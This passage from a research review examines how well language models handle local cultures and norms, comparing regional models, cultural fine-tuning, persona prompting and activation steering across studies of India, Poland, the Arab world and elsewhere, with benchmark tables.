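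The researchers divided the participants into four groups. In one, 24 people wrote without help. The others saw suggestions as they typed, which they could accept or ignore. Of these, 36 got suggestions from GPT-4o, 29 from Sarvam-M, and 26 from a version of Sarvam-M that had been told it was assisting an Indian user.

The team then used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and compared the assisted texts with the unassisted ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity to unassisted Indian writing was 0.559 for texts written with GPT-4o, 0.575 for those written with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 for those written with Sarvam-M and the extra instruction. Sarvam-M's advantage over GPT-4o was statistically significant but small, and the extra instruction made no significant difference.

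The suggestions themselves differed more. For food and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually proposed Diwali, while GPT-4o proposed Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom.

After the model was told that the user was Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian. But the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of lights and laughter.

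The barbecue example is a real mistake about custom. Pizza is a weaker example, because no Indian norm forbids liking it and the model had no information about the user's tastes. So the study shows more about a model's default assumptions and prose style than about its knowledge of norms. Those defaults still matter in practice, because few people state their nationality before writing an email.

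### Why the Indian models fell short

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on example requests machine-translated from English and used little original Hindi text. One collection of original Hindi text had only about 6,000 how-to articles. A small amount of translated text is unlikely to outweigh the vast amount of Western writing that the base models learned from.

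This explanation is a hypothesis, as the team did not train any models to test it. Krutrim-2 fits it poorly, since an Indian company seems to have pretrained the model from scratch, yet it still leaned towards American opinion. But much of the text available for pretraining is Western wherever the developer is based, so a new model can easily end up with the same lean. If the hypothesis is right, regional models trained on far more native text should do better.

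### Regional models that know more

The Polish model Bielik scores much higher than global models of similar size on questions about Polish language and culture. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (2025) introduced 600 such questions, covering history, geography, traditions, arts, grammar and vocabulary. Ociepa and colleagues report that Bielik scored 71.8 percent on them, about level with DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 times as many parameters. On Polish questions from a separate collection of school and professional exams, Bielik scored 69.0 percent, and the instruction-tuned version of its base model, Mistral 7B, scored 44.7 percent. Some of that difference may come from Bielik's larger size.

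Bielik's lead is much smaller on a test of implied meaning, which covers sentiment, language understanding and set phrases in difficult Polish texts. This test comes closer to measuring how well a model interprets what someone leaves unsaid, although the texts are not requests to an assistant.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Polish language and culture (%) | Implied meaning (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
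| Bielik 11B v3 | 11 | 71.8 | 3.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14 | 26.7 | 3.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 47.3 | 3.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 | 39.2 | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 685 | 71.0 | 4.03 |

The larger Qwen model answered only 39 percent of the questions about Polish language and culture correctly, yet it understood implied meaning slightly better than Bielik. General ability seems to make up for a lot of missing local knowledge on this kind of task, which would make sense if much of the background needed to understand implied meaning is not local.

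Arabic models show gains too. *Jais 3* reports average gains of 9 to 35 points over K2 Horizon on Arabic tests, depending on model size. Its two smallest models beat comparable open models on all ten benchmarks of Arabic domain knowledge. Some of these cover cuisine or cultural common sense, but others cover poetry, grammar and Islamic inheritance law, so they measure much more than everyday norms. The earlier *Jais 2* had the best average on four Arabic cultural benchmarks, although the much smaller Gemma 3 27B beat its largest model on one of them.

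The French results are weaker evidence. The French part of *MSQA* has only 84 questions. The French-oriented CroissantLLM answered 11 correctly (13.1 percent), and Qwen3, a general model of the same size, answered three (3.6 percent). *MSQA* treats the comparison only as evidence of a trend, because the two models differ in more than their French training.

A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model knows more about a culture. Among the Portuguese-language models that Branco and colleagues tested, the large version of Gervásio beat Llama only when Portugal was not mentioned. The small version followed the same pattern, scoring 11.3 percent to Llama's 9.8 without the country's name and 38.5 to Llama's 40.4 with it. Sabiá, a Brazilian model, scored only 27.8 percent on these questions about Portugal even when told which country they concerned. It is older and smaller than most of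 the others, but its low score at least shows that sharing a language does not guarantee knowledge of another country's culture.

### Learning the language or learning the culture

A regional model may answer more local questions correctly just because it reads the language better. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate language ability from cultural knowledge across 13 languages and about 80 models. They asked each model questions about local culture and questions with no cultural content, in both the local language and English.

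Their method estimates a model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function. The researchers subtracted a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language, first for the cultural questions and then for the others. The second difference measures general language skill, so subtracting it from the first leaves the local language's advantage on cultural questions.

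Meltemi, a Greek model adapted from Mistral 7B, showed 0.47 lower ability in Greek than in English on questions without cultural content. On Greek cultural questions, its ability was 0.48 higher in Greek. The cultural advantage of using Greek was therefore about 0.95, well above the average for general models tested on Greek. Two other adapted models, one Greek and one Polish, also beat the general-model average for their language, while a Persian and an Arabic model fell slightly below theirs.

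Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved language skill in Persian and Arabic. Their measure doesn't fully support this conclusion because it compares two languages within one model, so a model that learned new facts and could recall them equally well in both would show no gain. They also compared the adapted models with an average of general models rather than with each model's own base model. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that regional training can improve a model's language skill without adding much cultural knowledge, and that the outcome varies between models.

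### Frontier models on Egypt and Iraq

Regional models that beat others of their size often still trail the largest global models. On the Polish questions that Bielik did well on, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 95.8 percent.

Frontier models are less reliable on harder questions about particular Arab countries. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, asked native speakers to write 70 Egyptian and 33 Iraqi prompts and to grade the models' written answers. Correct points earned credit and errors lost it, so a score could fall below zero. About half of the prompts were cultural and the rest were about dialect. These were the average scores on the cultural ones:

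| Model | Egyptian (%) | Iraqi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 | 16.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 64.1 | −23.2 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 19.3 | −9.4 |

One Iraqi prompt was about what people call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. Iraqis name them after their colours, red and green. Muse Spark gave neither name. Instead, it gave slang for other amounts of money and a made-up explanation involving inflation after 2003.

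The gap between Egypt and Iraq is probably smaller than it looks, because the Egyptian graders were more lenient and only one person graded each answer. Abdoli and colleagues also discarded or revised prompts that a model answered perfectly, which lowered the scores. They did not test any regional models, so the study can't show whether Jais would have known about the banknotes. It does suggest that "Arabic" may be too broad a region, since a model that has learned Egyptian customs may not know Iraqi ones.

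### What a regional model's failure shows

The localized Indian models' mistakes about Indian life don't refute the claim that local norms are enough to understand a request, because that claim is about models that have the norms. Sarvam-M was trained on Indian languages but still treated passing the salt with the left hand as acceptable. Its training either never supplied the norm against this or erased it, so its failure can't show that having the norm is not enough.

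When a regional model succeeds, its training data can make the reason hard to identify. Bielik's trillion training tokens covered Polish customs, but also Polish politics, religion and family disputes. If Bielik understood Polish requests better than Mistral does, we couldn't tell whether the improvement came from learning Polish norms or Polish values.

The Indian study is more informative about whether a model needs to share a population's opinions to know its customs. Of the 11 models given the Pew test, Gajendra was the closest to Indian opinion, with a similarity of 0.61, but it had the lowest CulturalBench score on India, 45 percent. Mistral had a similarity of only 0.33 but scored 81 percent. This fits the prediction that a model can get better at local norms without changing its answers on value surveys, although Gajendra may be close to Indian opinion just because its answers were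 spread across the options.

The condition in which the researchers stated the relevant rule comes closest to testing whether knowing a norm is enough. Sarvam-M scored 35 percent when told only the country and 64 percent when told the rule, so many of its errors came from not having the norm. But even with the rule, it misjudged about a third of the stories, and Mistral and GPT-4o misjudged more than a fifth.

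## What does fine-tuning on material about one culture change?

Fine-tuning needs far less text than most regional models are trained on, and researchers can choose that text, so they can more easily tell what changed the model. They have mostly used survey answers, which show what people in a country value; descriptions of customs, which show how they behave; and general text in the local language, which may not mention the culture at all.

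### Training on survey answers

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a culture's survey answers helps a model with other tasks. They followed CultureLLM, an earlier method that turns World Values Survey questions and a culture's average answers into training examples. For each model, they trained one adapter for each of ten cultures. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the model's original weights stay fixed.

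The adapted models had to decide whether texts in the local language were offensive, which depends partly on local norms. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The version Meta had already trained to follow instructions fell from 30.0 to 28.0.

Even the pretrained model's improvement may have little to do with culture, since training also cut its share of unusable answers, such as nonsense, from 20 to 15 percent. The instruction-tuned version's share fell from 21 to 11 percent, yet its score dropped, so it apparently judged offensiveness less well in the answers it did give.

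Training on survey answers also lowered the models' average scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with exam questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics. The average fell by 1.5 points for the pretrained Llama and 2.6 for the instruction-tuned one, but scores varied widely between adapters. The pretrained model scored 48.7 with the Bengali adapter and 19.7 with the Turkish one, although Turkish opinions about family should not affect answers to biology questions.

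To find out whether the adapters had learned anything specific to a culture, Adilazuarda and colleagues tested each one on all ten cultures. If M(i, j) is the score of the adapter for culture i on texts from culture j, their measure of distinctiveness is the average over all cultures of

M(i, i) / max over j of M(j, i).

The score equals 1 if every culture's own adapter is the best for that culture. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76, so a culture's own adapter did on average 76 percent as well as the best of the ten. Gemma scored 0.81 and Qwen 0.92, so the blurring was milder in both, especially Qwen.

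Survey training can also make a model's survey answers more alike across countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on the answers of individuals from 14 countries and then had them answer as other people from those countries. Training moved the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of the real people, but the answers then varied little between countries. On a scale where 0 means people from different countries always answer alike, real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17 and 32 before training and below 11 after it.

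The models had learned to give popular answers. This helps them guess what an individual said, because the most common answer is often the best guess, but it removes the differences that cultural training is supposed to teach. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which tests models on survey questions they did not see in training, likewise reports that survey fine-tuning erases variation between cultures.

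### Subgroups in Singapore

A country's average answer may describe few of its people, especially if the country has several large religions. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on groups within Singapore. They found each group's most common answer to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. When asked how often they attend religious services, for example, women over 55 most often said once a week, and people aged 25 to 34 most often said never.

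The training set covered 50 groups, such as Buddhists or Chinese women. The test set covered 48 groups that combined characteristics in new ways, such as Chinese Buddhists. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 predicted 57.4 percent of the test groups' answers. Fine-tuning improved the accuracy of smaller open models by an average of 17.4 percent.

However, the test used the same 214 questions as the training. On 49 of them, every group had the same most common answer, so a model could get these right by memorising what Singaporeans usually say and ignoring the group. The better evidence is that some of the improvement carried over to free-form answers, which another language model compared with GPT-4.1's. But those questions were also about values, so the study doesn't show whether the models would give a Malay family better advice about a wedding.

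Before fine-tuning, the models were better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans. Fine-tuning improved average performance but widened the gaps between groups, at least on measures that account for how far off a wrong answer is.

### Adding descriptions of customs

Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained adapters on Wikipedia articles about each culture and on NormAd, the collection of etiquette stories that exposed Sarvam-M's mistake about passing the salt. The table gives the results for three instruction-tuned models:

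| Training material | Offensiveness: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | MMLU: Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| NormAd | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |
| Survey + NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
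| All three | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

Adding NormAd to the survey answers raised Llama's offensiveness score by 11 points but barely changed Gemma's and Qwen's. It also raised the adapters' distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama and by 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. Wikipedia had much less effect on distinctiveness, and adapters trained on all three sources were no more distinct than those trained on survey answers alone.

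Adding survey answers to NormAd training changed the offensiveness score by +2.5 points for Llama, +2.9 for Gemma and −0.6 for Qwen. Scores for NormAd alone varied by about as much between training runs. This fits the prediction that values add little once a model has the norms, but only loosely, because NormAd's stories show how values apply in everyday situations and so may teach some values too. Spotting an insult is also a different task from answering a request.

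The low MMLU scores after training on NormAd or Wikipedia alone probably don't mean the models lost knowledge. In an earlier version of the paper, Adilazuarda and colleagues suggested that the models had become worse at following instructions. That would also explain why adding survey answers restored the scores, since survey questions, like MMLU questions, require the model to pick an option.

### General text in the local language

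Training on ordinary text in a language takes less work than collecting customs, and a model might learn some of the culture along with the language. To test this in *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on general requests and answers in English, Dutch or Chinese. This data was unrelated to the test task, and one set consisted of programming questions. They then asked the models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a given statement as a stereotype.

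Most of the models improved. Qwen's F1 score on Dutch stereotypes rose from 0.21 to 0.31 after training on a Dutch set of 10,000 examples (on a scale from 0 to 1). But more data did not reliably help. Llama scored 0.37 on Dutch stereotypes before training, 0.36 after 10,000 examples from a larger Dutch set, 0.39 after 200,000 and 0.38 after 400,000.

The models probably did not learn about Dutch culture. The Dutch sets were translations or recreations of English ones, and a Dutch version of a programming question contains little about Dutch customs. English data also improved Llama's score on American stereotypes, from 0.27 to 0.38 with 10,000 examples, even though an American model should already have had plenty of American text.

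Spliethöver and colleagues offer another explanation. Every statement in the test stereotypes some group, and the models too often answered that people in the relevant country would recognise it. Safety training may make a model wary of such statements, and further fine-tuning can weaken that training. The models would then have improved by becoming less cautious, without knowing any more about the Netherlands.

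### The culture funnel

Fine-tuning on cultural material may partly make up for what developers leave out when they turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label which of 5.6 million examples from ten datasets contained cultural material. It found such material in 65 percent of the web pages in a pretraining collection, but in only 12 percent of the prompts in an instruction-tuning set, 18 percent of a preference-training set and under 1 percent of a reasoning-training set.

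The share therefore rose a little before it fell again. Much of the drop came from the choice of subjects, as mathematics made up 42 percent of the instruction examples and 89 percent of the reasoning ones. But the share also fell within subjects, going from 88 percent in pretraining to 49 percent in instruction tuning and 36 percent in preference training for the humanities and arts.

These figures probably exaggerate the decline. The labelling covered whole web pages but only the user's side of later examples, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival. Cultural labels are also hard to assign consistently, and even human labellers often disagreed. The category is much broader than norms, since it includes named foods and holidays, and 95 percent of translation tasks counted as cultural.

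Sahu and colleagues then tried two ways of using the labels. In one, they further trained Tiny Aya, a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the cultural examples from a translated instruction set. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd but fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, the benchmark of everyday life, and by 5 in mathematics. Filtering ordinary data for cultural content was evidently a poor substitute for writing material specifically about customs.

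The other approach worked better. It kept the whole instruction set and labelled the examples by kind of cultural content, subject, task, place and language. It often left labels out during training so that the model would learn to work without them. Compared with the same pretrained model trained on unlabelled data, the resulting model scored 8 points higher on NormAd and 6 higher on BBQ, a test of social bias, but 1 point lower on BLEnD.

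The labels added no customs to the training data, so the model must have got better at using what it had already learned from the examples or pretraining. That fits the difference between the tests, since BLEnD tests knowledge of facts, while NormAd tests whether the model can apply a custom to a situation. The experiment doesn't show that the cultural labels were responsible, because the model also received labels for subject, task and language.

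### When training on Spain helps with Algeria

If fine-tuning teaches a model the customs of one country, it should help mainly with questions about that country. Le Bellier (2026), in *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, tested this on six countries with BLEnD's multiple-choice questions. She used two lightweight methods that keep the model's weights fixed and learn a sequence of numbers that the model processes along with each question. The test questions came from templates not used in training.

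With the more powerful method, training on questions about Algeria raised the model's score on Algeria from 55 to 74 percent, while training on questions about Spain raised it to 63 percent. Training on any of the six countries improved the results on all the others. The lighter method transferred less well, and training on Spain lowered the score on Iran from 62 to 58 percent. Results often varied by 5 points or more between runs, so the result for any single pair of countries is weak evidence, but the overall pattern suggests that much of what the model learned was not specific to one country.

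The fine-tuned model's gains may come from learning how to take the test. Le Bellier checked this by training a model on questions with the country's name removed. That model scored 42 to 54 percent on the six countries, well below the untrained model's 55 to 74, and she concluded that learning the format could not explain the gains. But this control doesn't settle the matter. When a question about snacks names no country, all four options may be right somewhere, so the training rewards guessing. A fairer control would use questions with no cultural content but clear answers.

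The model may also have learned to pick whichever option goes best with the named country, as the simple program did on CulturalBench. That would raise its scores everywhere, even if it had learned nothing about Algeria.

Examples from one culture seem more likely to help with a distant one when the test is multiple choice. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) adapted two models with a dozen examples from Indonesia or the United States and tested them on Arab customs. On multiple-choice questions, these examples could work about as well as examples from the Arab world. When the models had to complete a text, examples from nearby cultures still helped most.

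Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, give a rough idea of how much the form of training can contribute. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about 16 countries and regions several times in English and in the local language. They treated the language with the more consistent answers as more reliable and trained the model on its best answer, together with a critique of a weaker one. The model's score on BLEnD's short-answer questions in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9 percent. The training questions were based on existing collections of cultural facts, but the model wrote the answers and critiques itself.

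When Soegeng and colleagues chose the training answers at random instead, the score still rose to 55.9 percent, over two-fifths of the full gain. They attribute this rise to the format of the training examples. Some of the random answers would also have been correct, so format alone may account for less of the gain.

### Do knowledge and values move together?

The third prediction was that a model can get better at local norms without moving closer to local opinion on value surveys. Testing this requires measuring both in the same model. *CAReDiO*, by Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), provides the most useful comparison and introduces a way to generate training data. A language model drafts questions and answers about a culture, then revises them to favour answers that simulated members of the culture agree on and that differ from those of other cultures.

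Yao and colleagues compared the result with six other datasets. CultureLLM and CulturePark are based on World Values Survey answers, and CultureSPA imitates survey questions. CultureBank comes from TikTok and Reddit, CultureInstruct from a large collection of web text, and CultureData from human-made collections of norms and other cultural knowledge. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. GlobalOpinionQA contains questions from Pew's international surveys.

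| Training data | CulturalBench, easy (%) | CulturalBench, hard (%) | GlobalOpinionQA (%) | World Values Survey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 38.9 | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| None, but told to role-play | 72.4 | 36.7 | 55.8 | 65.0 |
| CultureLLM | 71.8 | 34.8 | 57.1 | 65.5 |
| CulturePark | 72.0 | 34.4 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| CultureSPA | 70.9 | 36.3 | 52.8 | 62.0 |
| CultureBank | 72.3 | 27.3 | 56.4 | 62.5 |
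| CultureInstruct | 72.8 | 27.8 | 57.8 | 63.3 |
| CultureData | 72.8 | 40.1 | 57.4 | 64.7 |
| CAReDiO | 73.5 | 40.2 | 56.2 | 65.3 |

Fine-tuning can improve a model's survey answers without improving its cultural knowledge. CultureLLM brought Qwen almost 6 points closer to local answers on the World Values Survey, but Qwen's score on the hard version of CulturalBench fell by 4 points. Yao and colleagues note that CultureLLM has an advantage on value surveys because its training data come from such a survey.

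The prediction concerns the opposite case, where fine-tuning should be compared with role-play. Survey questions don't usually name a country, so nothing prompts an untrained model to give Polish answers unless it is told to answer as a Pole. Telling Qwen to role-play produces nearly all of CAReDiO's gain on the World Values Survey. Relative to role-play, CAReDiO added 3.5 points on hard CulturalBench questions and less than half a point on either value survey. CultureData, which contains the most material on norms, added 3.4 points on the hard questions and slightly lowered the World Values Survey score.

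That fits the prediction, but the pattern doesn't hold for the larger models. With Gemma 3 27B, CAReDiO added only 0.6 points to role-play's score on the hard questions and 3.4 on GlobalOpinionQA. CultureData lowered Gemma's score on the hard questions by 4 points. With GPT-4.1, CAReDiO again raised the GlobalOpinionQA score by about 3 points and left the score on the hard questions unchanged.

The test format also makes these results harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on CultureInstruct lowered Gemma's score on the hard version of CulturalBench from 46.6 to 18.2 percent, but on the easy version only from 82.1 to 76.2 percent. Both versions cover the same customs, so Gemma probably still knew most of them but had become worse at judging each option separately, as the hard version requires.

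A model's cultural knowledge and its survey answers can therefore change independently, which makes the third prediction plausible. But CulturalBench measures whether a model knows a custom, not whether it uses one. A direct test would train a model on norms alone, then check both its survey answers and its responses to requests. Adilazuarda et al. and Sahu et al. trained or tested models on norms but didn't report survey answers. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) added cultural norms to a model's training examples and used the World Values Survey as the test.

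## What changes when a model is prompted or steered towards a culture?

Prompting and steering influence how a model answers without further training. If a prompt that names Turkey makes a model better at questions about Turkey, the model must already have had the relevant knowledge without using it. These methods are therefore a good way to find knowledge about a place that a model has but doesn't use by default.

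### Answering as someone from another country

The usual form of cultural prompting goes back to *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The plain prompt told the model to respond to the survey as an average human being. The cultural prompt began, "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]". For all models but GPT-3, the researchers averaged the answers over ten wordings, which included replacing "average human being" with "typical person".

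All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries when the prompt didn't name a country. Naming one reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results of 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

For 29 percent of places, however, the prompt either didn't improve GPT-4o's answers or made them worse. GPT-4o's default answers were almost the same as Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, but when the prompt described it as a Finn, the distance grew to 2.43.

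The method also works on open models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five of them with the shorter prompt "You are a citizen of X." Average distances, which had ranged from 2.2 to 3.2, fell to between 1.0 and 2.0. The team then had a language model propose instructions, and a program kept the ones that brought the answers closest to the survey results for a training set of countries. On countries outside that set, the best of these prompts beat the handwritten one for four of the five models, and Llama 4's average distance fell from 2.01 to 0.82.

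That search optimised the same score the researchers used to evaluate the prompts, so the result may mainly show how well a prompt can fit ten survey questions. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on the map doesn't guarantee appropriate behaviour in open-ended use.

Results on another survey were less encouraging. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used 24 questions developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which score countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. For each model, they added up the differences between its scores and the countries' real scores on all six dimensions. Cultural prompting lowered this total for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek V3.1's total fell by 24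 percent, from 1,037 to 792, but Llama 3.1's rose by 27 percent.

France was the oddest case. When prompted to answer as French people, the models moved further from France overall, with their combined distance rising from 1,310 to 1,489, and all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. However, the scores rest on only 24 questions. On 10 of these, the average answer varied by only about a point across all models and countries, so one or two questions often determined the score on a dimension.

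All of these results concern survey values and leave norms untested.

### Three ways to mention a country

A user is more likely to mention where she lives than to tell a model to pretend to be from there. A researcher can also simply ask the model to predict what people in a country think. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the three approaches, which for Egypt would read:

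- "I am from Egypt."
- "Answer as if you are from Egypt."
- "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. Their score was

d(B, H) − d(R, H),

where B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R is its answer to the new prompt, H is the distribution of real answers in the country, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A positive score means that the prompt brought the model closer to local opinion. The average scores were as follows:

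| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts locals' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the models and tied with the persona for Claude. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance from local opinion by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. No model could have reached a distance of zero, because each gave a single answer to each question, while the people surveyed disagreed with each other.

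The models did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Smaller regional models had no advantage in predicting answers from their own regions. For three Arab countries, Jais 2 8B's predictions moved slightly further from people's actual answers (−0.022), while those of the four general models moved closer, by 0.036 to 0.121.

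Successful prediction means that a model can report a culture's views without adopting them. Someone in Cairo who asks whether to bring wine to a devout colleague's dinner needs an assistant that can predict the host's reaction. The assistant doesn't need to share the host's faith, or to give Egyptian answers when asked for its own opinion.

The comparison also suggests that a model answering "as an Egyptian" is probably making a prediction too, just a less accurate one. If so, its movement on the Inglehart–Welzel map is evidence that it knows something about Egyptian values, not that it now holds them. GPT-5.4's answers barely moved towards local opinion when the user only mentioned a country, but it could predict that opinion considerably better when asked. This makes it more plausible that a model could apply a place's norms without changing its own survey answers, although the experiment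 tested knowledge of values, not norms.

Every prompt, including the one asking for a prediction, ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure, so some models may have given their own view when they should have been predicting. Gemini also gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions.

### How far can survey answers be trusted?

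A model's survey answers can change for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 opinion questions for which they had data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked the model to write out its answer instead of giving its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

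The answer options given to a model can even create a preference. An earlier study concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, because the model favoured some countries when it had to pick between two. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o similar questions with "no preference" as an option, it chose that option every time.

They also found that personas worked badly. The average distance between the models' answers and those of the people they were told to imitate was 6.1 times the average distance between the 15 populations. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. Taken at face value, Brazilian opinion would be a better guide to Japanese opinion than a model told to answer as a Japanese person. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since a national average usually falls between the options and a model has to choose one.

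The answer format is unlikely to explain a change as large as GPT-4o's on Jordan. It could explain the differences between the three framings, which are much smaller and which Wedgwood and colleagues tested with only one format. Prediction beat the persona in all 13 countries for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which makes this explanation less likely, but another format could still have changed the ranking.

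### Naming the country or just using its language

The language someone writes in is often the only clue to where they live. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", but it answers "green" if the question mentions Japan.

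The team measured this gap with nearly 12,000 questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Some asked which of two names the user probably has, or which of two cities she lives in. Others concerned food, traditions and laws, and some came from CulturalBench, with the country's name removed. One option was always American and the other usually local. The gap is

P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + question in English) − P(local answer | question in Turkish).

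The gap was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models and reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2's average gap was 35 points with 9 billion parameters and 22 points with 27 billion.

Some of this comes from missing context rather than a failure by the models. No one can know which city a stranger lives in, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions when they came without context. The test, like the Portuguese questions that didn't name Portugal, mainly measures whether a model guesses the right country.

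Adding a single word before the question shrank the gap dramatically for every model and language. For Turkey, the researchers used "baklava", "Istanbul", "lira" or "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye). A city or a currency almost identifies the country, but ordinary requests often contain such words, as when someone asks what to cook for 500 lira.

Naming the country also made the models' writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues gave them 24 writing tasks, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Gemma 2 9B's responses rose from 0.337 to 0.368 when the prompt named the country. GPT-4o's rose less, from 0.317 to 0.324.

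GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the responses as more stereotypical when the prompt named the country. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a story with nothing Turkish in it can't contain a cliché about Turkey. But it is the same problem seen in Sarvam-M, which wrote like a tourist brochure when told that its user was Indian.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering tries to bring out a model's local knowledge without mentioning the country. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer j, every token has a hidden state h⁽ʲ⁾, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about the text so far. Steering changes those numbers directly. To steer a model towards Turkey, a researcher would do the following:

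1. Write two sets of prompts, D⁺ and D⁻, that differ in only one respect. Here, the prompts in D⁺ include "I live in Turkey" and those in D⁻ are the same questions without it.

2. Run the model on both sets and record the hidden state at the last token, t, of each prompt x. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

   v⁽ʲ⁾ = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h_t⁽ʲ⁾(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h_t⁽ʲ⁾(x),

   where the first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻.

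3. Add the vector to the hidden state of each new token while the model answers a different request:

   h̃_t⁽ʲ⁾(x) = h_t⁽ʲ⁾(x) + αv⁽ʲ⁾.

Both sets contain the same questions, so subtracting one average from the other removes what they share and leaves the effect of mentioning Turkey. The number α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction, which made the answers more American in this experiment.

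To find which layers to steer, Veselovsky and colleagues copied the hidden state from a prompt with cultural context into the model's run on a prompt without it, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. Local answers became more likely from about layer 23 and less likely again at about layer 30. The layers were the same whether the context came from the country's name or only from the language, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of clue similarly.

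### What steering recovered

The team tested steering on Gemma 2 9B. With only two options, one of them American, a vector could succeed by making the model avoid American answers. The researchers therefore also used a version with five options, each from a different country, where random guessing would score 20 percent. The table gives the share of local answers to questions in the local language:

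| Country | No context (%) | Steered (%) | Country named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
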